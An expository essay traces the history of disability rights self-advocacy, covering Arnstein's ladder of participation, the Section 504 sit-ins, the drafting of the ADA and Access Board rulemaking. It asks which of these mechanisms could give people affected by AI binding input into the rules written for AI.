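# Disability rights self-advocacy as a model for giving affected people a say in AI rules

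## Speaking for oneself, and the degrees of a say in decisions

Disability rights self-advocacy is the practice of disabled people speaking and organizing for themselves instead of leaving it to doctors, charities or relatives. In a narrower sense, the term refers to the movement of people with intellectual disabilities, later joined by autistic people, to do the same. The movement took shape in Scandinavia, Britain and North America in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Over the following decades, disabled people won formal rights to be consulted, both in the making of United States regulations and under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty. The treaty's expert body, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, wrote in *General comment No. 7 (2018) on the participation of persons with disabilities* that disabled people's views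 had previously been passed over in favor of those of third parties who claimed to represent them.

Anyone affected by advanced AI could make a similar complaint. Governments, standards bodies and companies are writing rules for AI systems, but most of the people whose lives or rights those rules change have no part in writing them. These affected people include those who don't use, make or buy the systems. Which, if any, of the mechanisms that disabled people won could give affected people input that the rule-writers cannot lawfully ignore?

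### Two views of disability

The medical view holds that the limits disabled people face come mainly from their bodies and minds, so the remedy is treatment or, failing that, compensation. The social view holds that these limits come from how society treats people with impairments, through outright segregation and through buildings and routines that take no account of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* notes that hardly anyone defends the medical view explicitly, though many professionals slip into it. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organization of disabled people, took the strongest version of the social view, holding that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". Critics object that this understates the disadvantage an impairment brings by itself, or that the bodily and social parts can't be separated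 so cleanly. Defenders reply that UPIAS never denied that impairments matter and only reserved the word "disability" for the exclusion. Neither view settles policy alone, since the cause of a disadvantage does not determine the best remedy. But the choice of view does affect who counts as an expert, because doctors know most about problems in the body, while people who keep running into barriers such as staircases and benefits offices have knowledge of them that doctors lack.

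UPIAS drew that conclusion at a meeting in London in November 1975 with the Disability Alliance, a federation of groups campaigning for a disability income. *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (UPIAS and Disability Alliance, 1976) contains an agreed summary of the argument. Both sides had accepted in advance that disabled people should take charge of their own lives, with others advising and helping. They disagreed about practice. Two UPIAS speakers pointed out that some 30 experts had worked out the Alliance's proposed payments before the Alliance had a constitution or any sure way of involving disabled people. Peter Townsend, speaking for the Alliance, said the experts were "really just to give dignity to an exchange of correspondence with the Prime Minister". His better argument was that a government finds it harder to play disabled groups off against one another when they speak through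 one body. Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS answered that organizing experts to speak for disabled people could only entrench their disability.

Another speaker, Charles Taylor of the National Federation of the Blind, described his group as an organization "of" blind people, not "for" them. An organization of persons with disabilities is one that disabled people lead, direct and govern, and in which they are a clear majority of the members. An organization for them, such as a charity or a service provider, serves them or speaks on their behalf. General Comment 7 later adopted this distinction in its reading of the treaty.

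### Two roots of self-advocacy

The independent living movement began with students at the University of California, Berkeley, who had severe physical disabilities. The best known, Ed Roberts, received personal care through a state program, and McDonald and Oxford stress in *History of Independent Living* that he hired, trained and fired the attendants himself. According to the National Park Service's *Ed Roberts*, he and others formed a group called the Rolling Quads, which pressed the university for classrooms and dormitories they could use. In 1972 the same circle founded the first Center for Independent Living, in Berkeley. It offered services and campaigned, as a charity might, but disabled people governed it, which the US Department of Labor's *Independent Living Movement* calls revolutionary for its time. Three years later California's governor swore Roberts in as head of the state's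 Department of Rehabilitation.

People with intellectual disabilities found it harder to win a say, because even sympathetic people doubted that they could have opinions worth consulting. An early leaflet from the American parents' association was titled *We Speak for Them*. The State of Minnesota's *We are people first* traces the change to Sweden in the late 1960s, where Bengt Nirje, who directed an association for people with intellectual disabilities, set up a club that mixed them with college students. The students were told to let the other members make their own decisions, including mistakes. In 1969 Nirje described a weekend course in which 16 adults with intellectual disabilities learned to debate, vote and chair a meeting. Conferences spread the idea to England in 1972, British Columbia in 1973 and Oregon in 1974. At a planning meeting for the Oregon conference, a man who was tired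 of the label "mentally retarded" said he wanted people to know him "as a person first", and the group became People First. OPB's *People First* credits residents of Fairview, a state institution in Oregon, with founding the group and puts attendance at the first convention at over 500; the Minnesota history puts it at nearly 600.

Non-disabled people were heavily involved in these beginnings. A parents' association arranged the Swedish courses, and advisers seem to have done much of the talking at the Canadian conference. One of the movement's own training films, on the Minnesota site, tells advisers to step back at the first sign that a group can manage without them, even if the group is about to make an avoidable mistake. It also warns groups that operate under a parents' or professionals' organization about conflicts of interest and tokenism. Self-advocates can have help, but the members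 make the decisions and the helpers work for them, as the attendants worked for Roberts.

The two traditions did not always develop together. UPIAS confined itself to physical impairment. Charlton (1998) drew on interviews with more than fifty activists in ten countries for *Nothing About Us Without Us*, but conceded that people with mental and cognitive disabilities were largely missing from the study.

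### "Nothing about us without us"

James Charlton's book made the slogan famous in English, but he did not coin it. He heard it in South Africa in 1993 from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who said they had picked it up from an Eastern European at an international disability rights conference. Rowland's own account, in *nothing about us without us* (2004), differs slightly. He placed the slogan's adoption among the protests of the 1980s, before the government lifted its ban on the liberation movements in 1990, but gave no date or source. He also admitted that he and his comrades had begun to forget things, so the order of events is uncertain.

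The Eastern European link is plausible because the phrase is old in Poland. Under *Nihil novi*, an act of 1505, the king could not make new general laws without the consent of the nobles' parliament, and Poles have long paraphrased the act as "nothing about us without us". The film director Krzysztof Kieślowski used the words in the title of a 1972 documentary about workers. Still, Charlton does not name the activist at the conference, so the Polish origin remains a good guess.

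The old act gave the nobles a veto, which is far more than a hearing, but it gave nothing to peasants or Jews, and the king could go on legislating about them alone. The slogan, as people use it today, leaves open both how strong the right is and who belongs to "us". Charlton took it as a demand for control. General Comment 7 repeats, almost word for word, his sentence about how the motto "resonates" with the movement's history, but uses it to support a duty to consult. Consultation gives people much less power than control, and a scale helps to show how much less.

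### A scale of strength

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US Department of Housing and Urban Development on citizen participation, published the best-known scale of how much say people have in decisions. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as power, the means by which powerless people come to share in setting policy and spending money. Arnstein called the lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because people may speak but cannot make anyone heed them. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of real power.

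Therapy, in Arnstein's list, means officials treating powerlessness as an illness of the powerless. This is close to the medical view of disability, applied to the poor. Her example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to classes on child care.

Arnstein knew the ladder was crude. She wrote that real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. For legal purposes, the ladder also lacks a rung for an authority's duty to respond to what people tell it and one for the courts. The scale in the table adds both. Most of the examples are Arnstein's and come from Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods, and related programs.

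| Degree of say | Example | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | An official in Providence explained in technical terms why the white half of a neighborhood would get four playgrounds and the black half two. | No |
| Commenting | Officials in New Haven asked a crowd for a show of hands on whether it wanted a health clinic. | No |
| Commenting, with a duty on the authority to answer | A US agency that proposes a rule must respond to the significant public comments before the rule becomes final. | Yes |
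| Reserved seats without a vote | Residents sat on Model Cities advisory committees, and officials judged whether their advice was feasible. | No |
| Votes | A residents' corporation in New Haven held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed its plan. | Yes |
| A veto | In Philadelphia no plan could go to the city council until the residents' organization had settled its differences with the planners. | Yes |
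| A right to sue | A lawsuit won Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people, its first member of Congress in 1968. | Yes |

Input is binding when a decision-maker cannot lawfully ignore it, because it carries votes, a veto, a duty to answer with reasons, or a court remedy. Some binding degrees rank below non-binding ones. A person with a non-voting seat hears the argument early and may well have more influence than someone who mails in a comment, yet officials can disregard everything the seat-holder says, while an agency that skips a significant comment has broken the law. Binding input can still lose. An agency can answer an objection and reject it. Philadelphia's residents had five of eleven seats on their policy committee, so the other six members could outvote them, and their leverage came from the veto. A lawsuit usually comes after the decision, and a judge who finds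 a fault will often just send the matter back to the same officials. The right to sue comes last because the other rights are worth little if nobody can enforce them.

Weak forms of input sometimes change decisions. In Denver, local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare checks. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But nothing obliged the planners to do this, which makes weak forms of input hard to rely on.

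The value of a right also depends on where in the chain of decisions it applies. New Haven's residents had a majority on their board, but federal law gave the elected city council the final decision on every Model Cities plan. Residents also need an organization to make use of their formal rights. Arnstein thought partnership worked best where residents had leaders who answered to them, money to pay those leaders, and technicians and lawyers they could hire and fire. The Philadelphia group had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month for these purposes. By her count, about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of them angry residents had forced it.

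### Capture and neglect

Capture occurs when a body or procedure comes to serve an interest other than the one it is meant to serve. Arnstein does not use the term, but she gives many examples on the bottom rung of her ladder. Anti-poverty agencies created neighborhood councils with no real powers, then cited them as proof of grassroots support. In a scenario she called almost typical, council members sign a proposal for a new service center without learning that the builder is the mayor's brother-in-law. Some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant black leaders to silence them.

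Neglect is simpler than capture. Officials forget to ask, ask too late, or don't read the answers. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages and then called community leaders to a hasty meeting to endorse it. The residents threatened a protest, got a couple of weeks to read the document, and replaced its section on participation with their own, which the city submitted word for word. Time and a credible threat fixed the neglect, but they would not fix capture, where meetings take place on schedule and comments get replies but the person in the seat answers to someone else. Fixing capture requires attention to who may hold the seat, who chooses them and who pays them. Capture is also harder to detect from outside, because members of a captured committee can still attend regularly.

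### Frontier AI standards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI standard is a rule, code or technical specification for how developers must test, document, secure or release such models. Four kinds of organization can write one. A legislature can pass a statute, as California's did in 2025 when it required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. An agency can issue regulations or guidance under powers granted by a legislature. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can draft a technical specification through committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. The specification is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. A company can write its own policy on when a model is too dangerous to release, and can usually rewrite it. How affected people can influence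 a standard depends on who writes it. They can vote legislators out, and in the United States they can comment on an agency's proposed rule and sometimes sue over the result. To influence a standards body, they need a seat on the committee and often the money and technical knowledge to use it. A company drafting its own policy doesn't have to respond to them unless a law or contract requires it.

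## How disabled Americans won influence over federal law, 1973 to 1990

In 1973 disabled Americans could influence a federal rule only in the ways everyone else could, by voting, petitioning an agency, commenting on a proposal or going to court. No law required the government to consult them specifically, even about rules that affected only them. By 1990 they had won a set of civil rights regulations, defended it against an administration that wanted to rewrite it, and helped write the Americans with Disabilities Act, which extended the same principles to most private businesses. Protest, the usual explanation, accounts for much of this, especially the occupation of a federal building in San Francisco in April 1977. But a little-noticed lawsuit, a relationship between two bridge partners, and a bill written by a council of Reagan appointees also contributed.

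### The Section 504 regulations, 1973 to 1977

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars any program that receives federal money from excluding or discriminating against an "otherwise qualified handicapped individual" solely because of the handicap. The clause applied widely, because schools, universities, hospitals and local governments all took federal money. Disabled people had not asked for it. Young (1997), in *Equality of Opportunity*, the National Council on Disability's history of the period, found that congressional staff added it late in the drafting, modeling the words on the ban on racial discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. No witness had suggested it at the hearings, and no member of Congress mentioned it on the floor. President Nixon vetoed the larger bill twice, mainly over its cost, without mentioning the clause. The staff apparently feared that people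 would finish federally funded job training only to have employers turn them away. In 1972, Senator Hubert Humphrey had openly proposed an amendment to add disability to the Civil Rights Act itself. It did not advance, because no organized constituency supported it and civil rights advocates worried that Congress might make other changes to the act once it was open to amendment.

The clause passed partly because few people noticed it, but for the same reason Congress gave no instructions for applying it. The text did not expressly call for regulations, and without them schools and hospitals could not know what they had to do. The Nixon administration did nothing. Under President Ford, the job of writing the regulations went to the Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), whose lawyers had learned from racial segregation that voluntary compliance was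 not enough. Their draft reached the head of the department in July 1975. Shortly afterwards, David Mathews became secretary, asked for further analysis and sent the draft to a private firm for review.

Jim Cherry, who had a rare muscle disease, had been pressing the department from his hospital room at the National Institutes of Health. Officials told him that Section 504 was only a policy statement. Cherry (2001), in *Cherry v. Mathews*, recalled asking national disability groups to join him in a lawsuit. None would, and some were hostile to the idea of civil rights for disabled people because they depended on fundraising and rehabilitation services. A public interest law institute at Georgetown University took the case for free, and a group of disabled people from his hometown of Louisville joined as co-plaintiff. Cherry paid the court costs out of his veteran's disability pension.

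They filed suit in February 1976. The department argued that Section 504, unlike other civil rights statutes, did not explicitly require it to issue regulations. In *Cherry v. Mathews* (1976), Judge John Lewis Smith of the United States District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that the text contained no such requirement. But he reasoned that a ban on discrimination needed regulations to put it into effect, and that committee reports from 1974 showed Congress expected a full set quickly. He ruled on 19 July that Secretary Mathews had to issue them. He set no deadline because the problems were hard, but kept the case open to prevent "further unreasonable delays". Mathews had published a formal proposal three days before the ruling. The pending suit probably hurried him, though he also faced a congressional hearing in May and a demonstration in his office that spring.

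The order required the department to issue a rule but let it decide the contents. After six months of public comment and minor revisions, Mathews received a final text on 10 January 1977. On 18 January, instead of signing it, he sent it to a Senate committee for review, which Young calls unprecedented. The court ordered him the same day to stop delaying. Cherry remembers the judge holding Mathews in contempt, but Young mentions only the order. The Ford administration ended on 20 January.

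Jimmy Carter had promised during his campaign to get the regulations signed, but his secretary at HEW, Joseph Califano, wanted to review them first. Califano worried about the cost, resisted covering drug and alcohol abusers, and proposed making individual programs accessible instead of requiring broad structural changes. By this time disabled people could respond through the American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities, which activists had set up in 1974 and 1975. It was the first major body to bring together groups with different disabilities. It had already threatened to carry black coffins to the 1976 Republican convention and had worked with Democrats to get Carter's promise. On the second day of the new administration, its people went to HEW and demanded a signature within 30 days. On 18 March they wrote to Carter, setting a deadline of 4 April.

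Califano met the coalition's leaders that afternoon but did not sign. The next day demonstrators went to the department's headquarters and nine of its regional offices. In Washington about fifty of them spent the night in Califano's waiting room. Guards tore out the telephones and let in no food, and the demonstrators left the following afternoon after a vote. In San Francisco the demonstrators stayed, and the group grew to well over 100. Officials tried to starve them out too, even though some of the demonstrators depended on attendants, medication or catheters. The officials stopped after Governor Jerry Brown and others intervened. The Black Panthers brought Easter dinner, and a gay activist group smuggled in walkie-talkies. Califano signed on 28 April without changing the text, and the occupiers went home two days later.

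Cherry believes the sit-ins delayed the signing. Victor Kramer, who directed the Georgetown institute, was a friend and former law partner of Califano's, and his lawyers were working with the new review team and saw no sign that it was weakening the draft. Cherry naturally wants the lawsuit to get credit, but Young, who admires the demonstrators, agrees that Califano would have had to sign eventually. They disagree about what he would have signed. Young thinks the protests made it extremely difficult for Califano to water down the rules, which seems more likely than Cherry's version, given the reservations Califano had already expressed. Judge Smith's order in Cherry's suit required regulations, but nothing in it would obviously have stopped the department from issuing weaker ones.

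### The defense of the regulations, 1981 to 1983

President Reagan came to office promising to cut regulation, and he put Vice President George Bush in charge of a task force to do it. Bush's counsel, C. Boyden Gray, ran the task force. The Section 504 rules were an early target, along with the rules on educating disabled children. Many activists suspected that the administration had started with these rules because it thought disabled people were the least organized civil rights group. An order President Carter had signed in late 1980 let the Attorney General issue new civil rights regulations after consulting the departments and agencies they would affect, as Mirga (1983) explained in *U.S. Abandons Attempt To Weaken Handicapped-Rights Rules*. Disabled people had no corresponding right to be consulted, although the changes would affect them more.

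Disability groups learned of the plans through leaks, obtaining a Justice Department draft in January 1982. In February, *Deregulation Efforts Proceeding Rapidly* (Foster and Matzke, 1982) reported on drafts circulating there, in the Education Department and in the White House budget office. The budget office's version leaked in March. It would have allowed a federally funded program, in some cases, to weigh the cost of accommodating a person against the person's "social value" (Young's wording) or "potential contributions to society" (Mirga's). It would also have applied the law only to the particular program that received the money, leaving the rest of the institution free to discriminate. Robert Funk, a lawyer who fought the proposal, said, "This was a cost-benefit analysis of how human you are."

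Funk had helped found the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund in 1980. It grew out of the independent living center in Berkeley and had opened a Washington office only the year before the leaks. He and his colleague Pat Wright called together nine organizations, which chose the Fund to lead. Independent living centers and parents' groups spread the word around the country, and by 1983 the White House had received more than 40,000 letters. Reagan Library (2025) holds the file on one of them. The writer dated it 12 February 1982, but the White House did not refer it until 29 March, and then sent it to the health department, which had no authority over schools. The department forwarded it to William Bradford Reynolds, the head of civil rights at the Justice Department, who was the right official to receive it.

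The education proposals caused even more anger. Gray held hearings in several parts of the country, and thousands of disabled people and parents came to object. Majorities in both houses of Congress signed a letter urging Reagan to support full funding of the education law. Before the end of 1982, the administration withdrew the most contentious changes "for further study".

The movement also had a private channel to Gray. Evan Kemp, who ran a small disability rights center sponsored by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, had played bridge with him for over ten years. Kemp, Wright and Funk met Gray repeatedly, and Young credits the friendship with turning Gray into a mediator between the Justice Department and the movement. Gray's memo to the White House of 25 February 1983, which survives in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Handicapped Regulations*, is cooler in tone. Reynolds was determined to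 publish the changes and hold hearings. Gray reported that his own office and the budget office approved of the proposals "as a matter of law and policy", but he called the decision political. He expected disabled groups to use the hearings to attack the administration on several fronts, and thought nobody else was likely to speak up in support. He added that disabled people, unlike most organized minorities, tended to vote Republican. The Republican leader in the House, Robert Michel, was strongly opposed and ready to telephone the Attorney General.

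There was also little to gain. Gray noted that agencies and courts had already delivered the big savings, in transportation and construction. For example, the Congressional Research Service (1981) had reported that the Transportation Department was rewriting its accessibility rule because an appeals court had found that the rule required more than Section 504 allowed. The movement was defending the protections that remained after these losses.

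Gray was writing for political staff, so he stressed politics, and we can't tell from the memo how much Kemp influenced him. But it does suggest why Kemp's arguments could work. The letters and hearings had shown the White House the political damage it would suffer by going ahead with the changes. By then, the changes would do little more, in Gray's words, than make the rules "more readable and understandable". Kemp could get Gray to listen, but without the campaign Gray would have had much less to tell his colleagues.

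On 21 March Bush wrote to disability leaders that extensive change was not required and that the courts could clarify the few points still in doubt. Wright gave the final score as "Handicapped 504, Reagan Administration 0", but she also saw a loophole in the remark about courts, and her worry was justified. Mirga (1983), in *Handicapped-Rights Groups Wary of New U.S. Rule*, reported that within weeks the Justice Department had sent 91 federal agencies a model regulation for their own programs, which Congress had brought under Section 504 in 1978. The model excused an agency from any change that would fundamentally alter a program. The department took this language from a 1979 Supreme Court decision against a deaf woman who had applied to a nursing school. Advocates called the model a breach of faith, but Bush had promised only to leave the existing regulation alone, and the administration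 was free to write a new one without consulting them.

### The writing of the Americans with Disabilities Act, 1984 to 1990

The first draft of the Act came from inside the government, from the National Council on the Handicapped, which Congress renamed the National Council on Disability in 1988. The president appointed all fifteen members, and Reagan replaced nearly all of them in 1982. The new members surprised him with a 1983 report calling for a comprehensive equal rights law. The administration declined to pay for printing it. The chairman had also opposed the administration's plan to end the vocational rehabilitation program, and later that year the administration asked him to step down. Congress then made the council independent, though some members of Congress would have preferred to abolish it, and gave it until February 1986 to review every federal disability program.

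The council's vice-chairman, Justin Dart, a wheelchair user with private means, had visited every state to ask disabled people what they needed, and now did so again. Robert Burgdorf, the staff lawyer who wrote most of the council's 1986 report, *Toward Independence*, had lost much of the use of one arm to polio as a baby, according to ABA Journal's *10 Questions*. The report's first recommendation was an anti-discrimination law. To suit its audience, the report used the term "equal opportunity" instead of civil rights, and the council avoided asking for large spending increases. A week before publication, a White House official still threatened to block it, complaining that it was "so liberal, Ted Kennedy wouldn't produce it", but his superior overruled him. Burgdorf's memoir, ADA Chronicles' *Drafting and Introduction of the Original ADA Bill*, also credits Reynolds with getting Reagan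 to sign a letter endorsing the report's goals.

The council also helped design a national poll, for which the Harris agency interviewed 1,000 disabled people. Two-thirds of those of working age had no job, and two-thirds of that group wanted to work. Congress admired the report and the poll but did not act on them, and after almost a year the council's staff decided to write the bill themselves.

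Burgdorf had a preliminary draft by February 1987. The staff listed just under fifty people to consult and reached most of them. Wright told the staff to show the draft to lawyers who brought cases and ask, "Could you litigate with this?" Ed Roberts and two other leaders of the independent living movement asked why the council didn't simply amend the Civil Rights Act. Burgdorf describes most responses as encouraging or noncommittal. The staff chose whom to consult, and the council didn't have to follow the advice.

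A consortium of Washington disability organizations opposed the council's bill because it restated Section 504, which would give a hostile administration a chance to rewrite the regulations. The consortium wanted to leave existing law alone and legislate around it, an approach its members called the "donut hole". The council voted down the consortium's changes in November 1987. Three days later Senator Lowell Weicker, a Connecticut Republican who had agreed to sponsor the bill, met with several of the groups, and he and Senator Tom Harkin decided to take Section 504 out. They also dropped health insurance, partly because insurance was a major industry in Weicker's state. Disability representatives from across the country endorsed both cuts at a meeting the following February. The organizations could not overrule the council, but they had influence over the bill because the council needed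 a sponsor and the sponsor needed their support.

Weicker and Representative Tony Coelho, who had epilepsy, introduced the bill in April 1988. They wanted publicity, an endorsement from both presidential candidates, and evidence, and did not expect the bill to pass that year. Only seven of the 95 witnesses at two congressional hearings were government officials. The others were disabled people, parents, and people who worked with them, and they spoke from experience. Patricia Deegan described a woman who told mental health workers that she was pregnant. The workers and the staff of an emergency room took this for a delusion, and she miscarried on the street that night. Dart, now chairing a congressional task force, held 63 more public forums and delivered boxes of such accounts to Congress.

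Weicker lost his seat that November. Harkin and Senator Edward Kennedy took over the bill, which they thought was too ambitious to pass. Their aides Robert Silverstein and Carolyn Osolinik rewrote it line by line between January and March 1989, with disability lawyers at hand. The table is based on Young's comparison of the two versions.

| Subject | Bill of 1988 | Bill of 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as disabled | Anyone with a physical or mental impairment, a record of one, or a perceived one | The impairment itself must substantially limit a major life activity |
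| When an employer may refuse an accommodation | Only if it would threaten the existence of the business or alter its essential nature | If it would cause "undue hardship", judged case by case |
| Existing shops, hotels and similar places | Remove nearly all barriers within five years | Make changes that are "readily achievable" |
| Public transportation | Refit all vehicles and stations | Buy accessible new vehicles and refit key stations |
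| Private businesses open to the public | Only the kinds in the Civil Rights Act, mainly lodging, eating and entertainment | Nearly all, including shops and doctors' offices |
| Telephone service for deaf people | A general ban on discrimination | Operators who relay between text and speech |
| Remedies | Agency orders, and lawsuits for damages in general | Lawsuits over employment and public services only, and agency action for the rest |

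Disabled people gave something up in most of these changes. The old rule on refusing an accommodation was nicknamed "the bankruptcy provision", and opponents could have used it to defeat the whole bill. In return, the new version covered far more businesses. ADA Chronicles records "pastrami sandwiches but not prescriptions" as the supporters' battle cry for broad coverage during the Senate debates. A law that copied the 1964 list would have opened a drugstore's lunch counter to disabled customers, but not its pharmacy.

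Before circulating the draft more widely, Silverstein and Osolinik took it to a group of disability representatives, who once questioned them for hours. Some were outraged, and one independent living leader recalled that "lots of people felt let down". The representatives eventually accepted the draft because they did not think they could get more and feared that a split would make room for a weaker Republican bill.

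The people who bargained for the movement were unelected, and their loose coalition had no voting members or formal offices. Wright, who was legally blind and whose colleagues called her "the General", set strategy with Ralph Neas, the director of the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, an alliance of more than 185 organizations. Arlene Mayerson of the Defense Fund led the legal work. Funk had helped to hire her over applicants who had worked with disabled children, because he wanted someone without fixed ideas about what was good for disabled people. Chai Feldblum of the American Civil Liberties Union did much of the daily drafting, and Burgdorf, who had left the council, took part in every revision. On the government side, Funk was by then a White House negotiator for President Bush, and Kemp chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Many of the coalition's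 leaders had no disability. Some disabled people resented this and pointed out that one would expect women to lead a women's organization.

The coalition's one firm rule was to sacrifice no group of disabled people, "no matter how politically impotent or how stigmatized". The rule held less well in the Senate in 1989 than in the House the following year. In the Senate, late objections led to a list of disfavored conditions that the law would not cover. Before the House voted in May 1990, business groups lobbied hard, and disabled demonstrators left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. Nearly all the amendments that would have weakened the bill failed. One that restaurant owners had urged passed, allowing employers to move people with AIDS and other contagious diseases out of food-handling jobs, even without evidence that food could spread the disease. The coalition and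 its sponsors in Congress announced that they would rather have no Act than accept this amendment. After nearly two months, Senator Orrin Hatch worked out a compromise, and Bush signed the Act on 26 July 1990.

### Protest, and what it needed

The best evidence that protest can work on its own comes from outside the three episodes. In March 1988 students at Gallaudet, a university for deaf people in Washington, shut the campus after the trustees passed over two deaf candidates for president. The students also demanded a deaf majority on the board. Within a week the trustees had appointed one of the candidates and agreed to change the board's membership. A group called ADAPT disrupted the public transit association's yearly meetings from 1983 onward, and by 1989 the association had largely stopped fighting wheelchair lifts. In both cases, as with Califano in 1977, the demonstrators wanted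 a simple yes from a single decision-maker. At Gallaudet, however, a congressman was also threatening the federal money that made up three-quarters of the university's budget. Protest is much less useful for deciding what "undue hardship" should mean, because that takes people who can argue over a draft for months.

A lawsuit could establish a legal duty, as Cherry's did, but courts also ruled against disabled people. The movement's lawyers needed votes in Congress partly to reverse those losses, and in 1986 alone Congress passed three laws to undo such Supreme Court decisions. Wright and Mayerson campaigned for these and other laws alongside the wider civil rights movement, which made them known and trusted on Capitol Hill before the Americans with Disabilities Act was introduced.

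Coalitions were fragile. The coalition that had organized the sit-ins depended on grants and closed in 1985 after internal quarrels and Reagan's budget cuts. In a new foreword in 2010, Young called the unity behind the Act a unique moment and wrote that disabled people had since largely returned to competing priorities.

The movement had allies inside government partly by luck. Weicker had a son with Down's syndrome, Harkin a deaf brother, and Kennedy a son who had lost a leg to cancer. Bush had lost a daughter to leukemia, and he learned about disability policy largely because he was put in charge of cutting it. The 1988 election also helped. Some activists advised the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, to restrain his support for the bill so that Bush could go further. Bush did, and a Harris poll on the eve of the vote suggested that disabled voters had helped him win. Young doubts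 that the Act could have passed in 1980, although most of its legal groundwork was already in place.

Another movement could copy the lawsuits and the lobbying, but it could hardly count on having a president whose family history made him sympathetic. The Act also did not make these advantages permanent. Federal agencies still had to write the detailed rules, and the law gave disabled people's organizations no right to be consulted beyond the public's chance to comment.

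## Writing the detailed rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 to 2026

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires new buildings to be "readily accessible to and usable by" disabled people, but it doesn't specify how wide a doorway must be, how steep a ramp can be, or how high a bank can mount a cash machine. Congress left those decisions to federal agencies. One of them, the Access Board, must by law include disabled people among its members, and it has often asked disability organizations to help work out a rule before its staff draft it. But the Board can't enforce most of what it writes, and the departments that can enforce it have sometimes taken more than a decade to adopt it.

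### From guidelines to enforceable standards

Congress created the Access Board in 1973, in the same law as Section 504. The president appoints 13 of its members from the general public, and a majority of these must be disabled. Twelve federal departments and agencies fill the other seats. The Board's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Justification & Agency Performance Plan* (2026) lists 23 staff, seven vacancies, and a budget request of just under $10 million, the same as the year before.

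According to the Access Board, a typical rule starts with a committee of disability groups, industry and officials, who try to agree on recommendations. The Board's staff turn these into a draft and estimate what the rule will cost. The White House budget office reviews the draft, usually within 90 days, and the Board can't publish it without the office's clearance. The public then has 90 to 120 days to comment, and the Board holds hearings. The Board revises the text, sends it to the budget office again and publishes the final guidelines.

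For most purposes, the guidelines are only advice until a department adopts them as standards. The Justice Department does this for most businesses and state and local governments, and the Transportation Department does it for public transit. Adoption takes another rulemaking, with its own proposal and comments. The Act requires the departments' standards to be consistent with the Board's "minimum guidelines", so a department can require more than the Board did but not less. An industry that loses an argument before the Board can make it again to the department, and disability groups then have to answer it again.

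Notice and comment requires officials to answer significant objections at both stages, but it doesn't require them to act quickly. The dates in the table come from the Board's list.

| Guidelines | First public notice | Board's final version | Justice Department's adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings in general | August 1990 | July 1991 | July 1991 |
| Courthouses, prisons and other state and local facilities | December 1992 | January 1998 | 2010 |
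| Building elements for children | February 1993 | January 1998 | 2010 |
| Play areas | December 1995 | October 2000 | 2010 |
| Sports and recreation | February 1993 | September 2002 | 2010 |
| Full revision of the 1991 guidelines | April 1994 | July 2004 | 2010 |
| Sidewalks and street crossings | December 1992 | August 2023 | None listed by January 2026 |

The 1991 guidelines came out quickly because Congress had set deadlines. The Act gave the Board nine months and the Justice Department a year, and both published on the Act's first anniversary. Congress set no deadline for adopting later guidelines, so a city that built a playground in 2005 did not have to follow the playground guidelines the Board had issued in 2000.

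The Board also moved fast on two other tasks with deadlines. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required it to write guidelines for telephone equipment, which it finished in February 1998. A law of August 1998 rewrote Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers the electronic equipment and software that federal agencies buy or use. The Board issued standards in December 2000, and four months later they were part of the government's purchasing rules. Section 508 also required the Board to consult industry and nonprofit groups, including organizations "representing individuals with disabilities". None of the laws in the previous section had given disability groups such a right. Section 508 did not distinguish between groups run by disabled people and groups that serve them.

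### Committees that reached agreement

The Board set up 14 committees between 1993 and 2013. The one with the broadest task reviewed all of the 1991 guidelines. The preamble to the Access Board's *36 CFR Parts 1190 and 1191 ADA and ABA Accessibility Guidelines* names the committee's 22 members. Seven were disability organizations, including the American Council of the Blind, the Maryland Association of the Deaf, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and the World Institute on Disability, which Ed Roberts had helped to found. The Arc, which began as the parents' association that published *We Speak for Them*, also had a seat. Most of the other seats went to architects, building owners, a manufacturers' group and the officials who write and enforce building codes.

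Seven members out of 22 would lose a vote, but the committee worked by consensus, which gave a minority bargaining power. The full committee met six times between October 1994 and August 1996, and its subcommittees met far more often. It reorganized the guidelines to read like a building code and worked with the private committee behind the main national accessibility standard to remove differences between the two documents. These changes mattered because architects and inspectors work from codes. An inspector can stop a bad ramp at the drawing stage, while a violation of the Act is usually discovered only when a disabled person complains or sues.

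The committee also took up a dispute among blind people over "detectable warnings", the raised domes they can feel underfoot at the edge of a train platform or the bottom of a curb ramp. In 1994 the Board and the two departments had suspended the requirement to install them at curb ramps to wait for research. In 1995 two transit agencies and an organization of blind people petitioned the Board to review the requirement for platforms as well. The committee recommended keeping the domes on platforms and dropping them at curb ramps.

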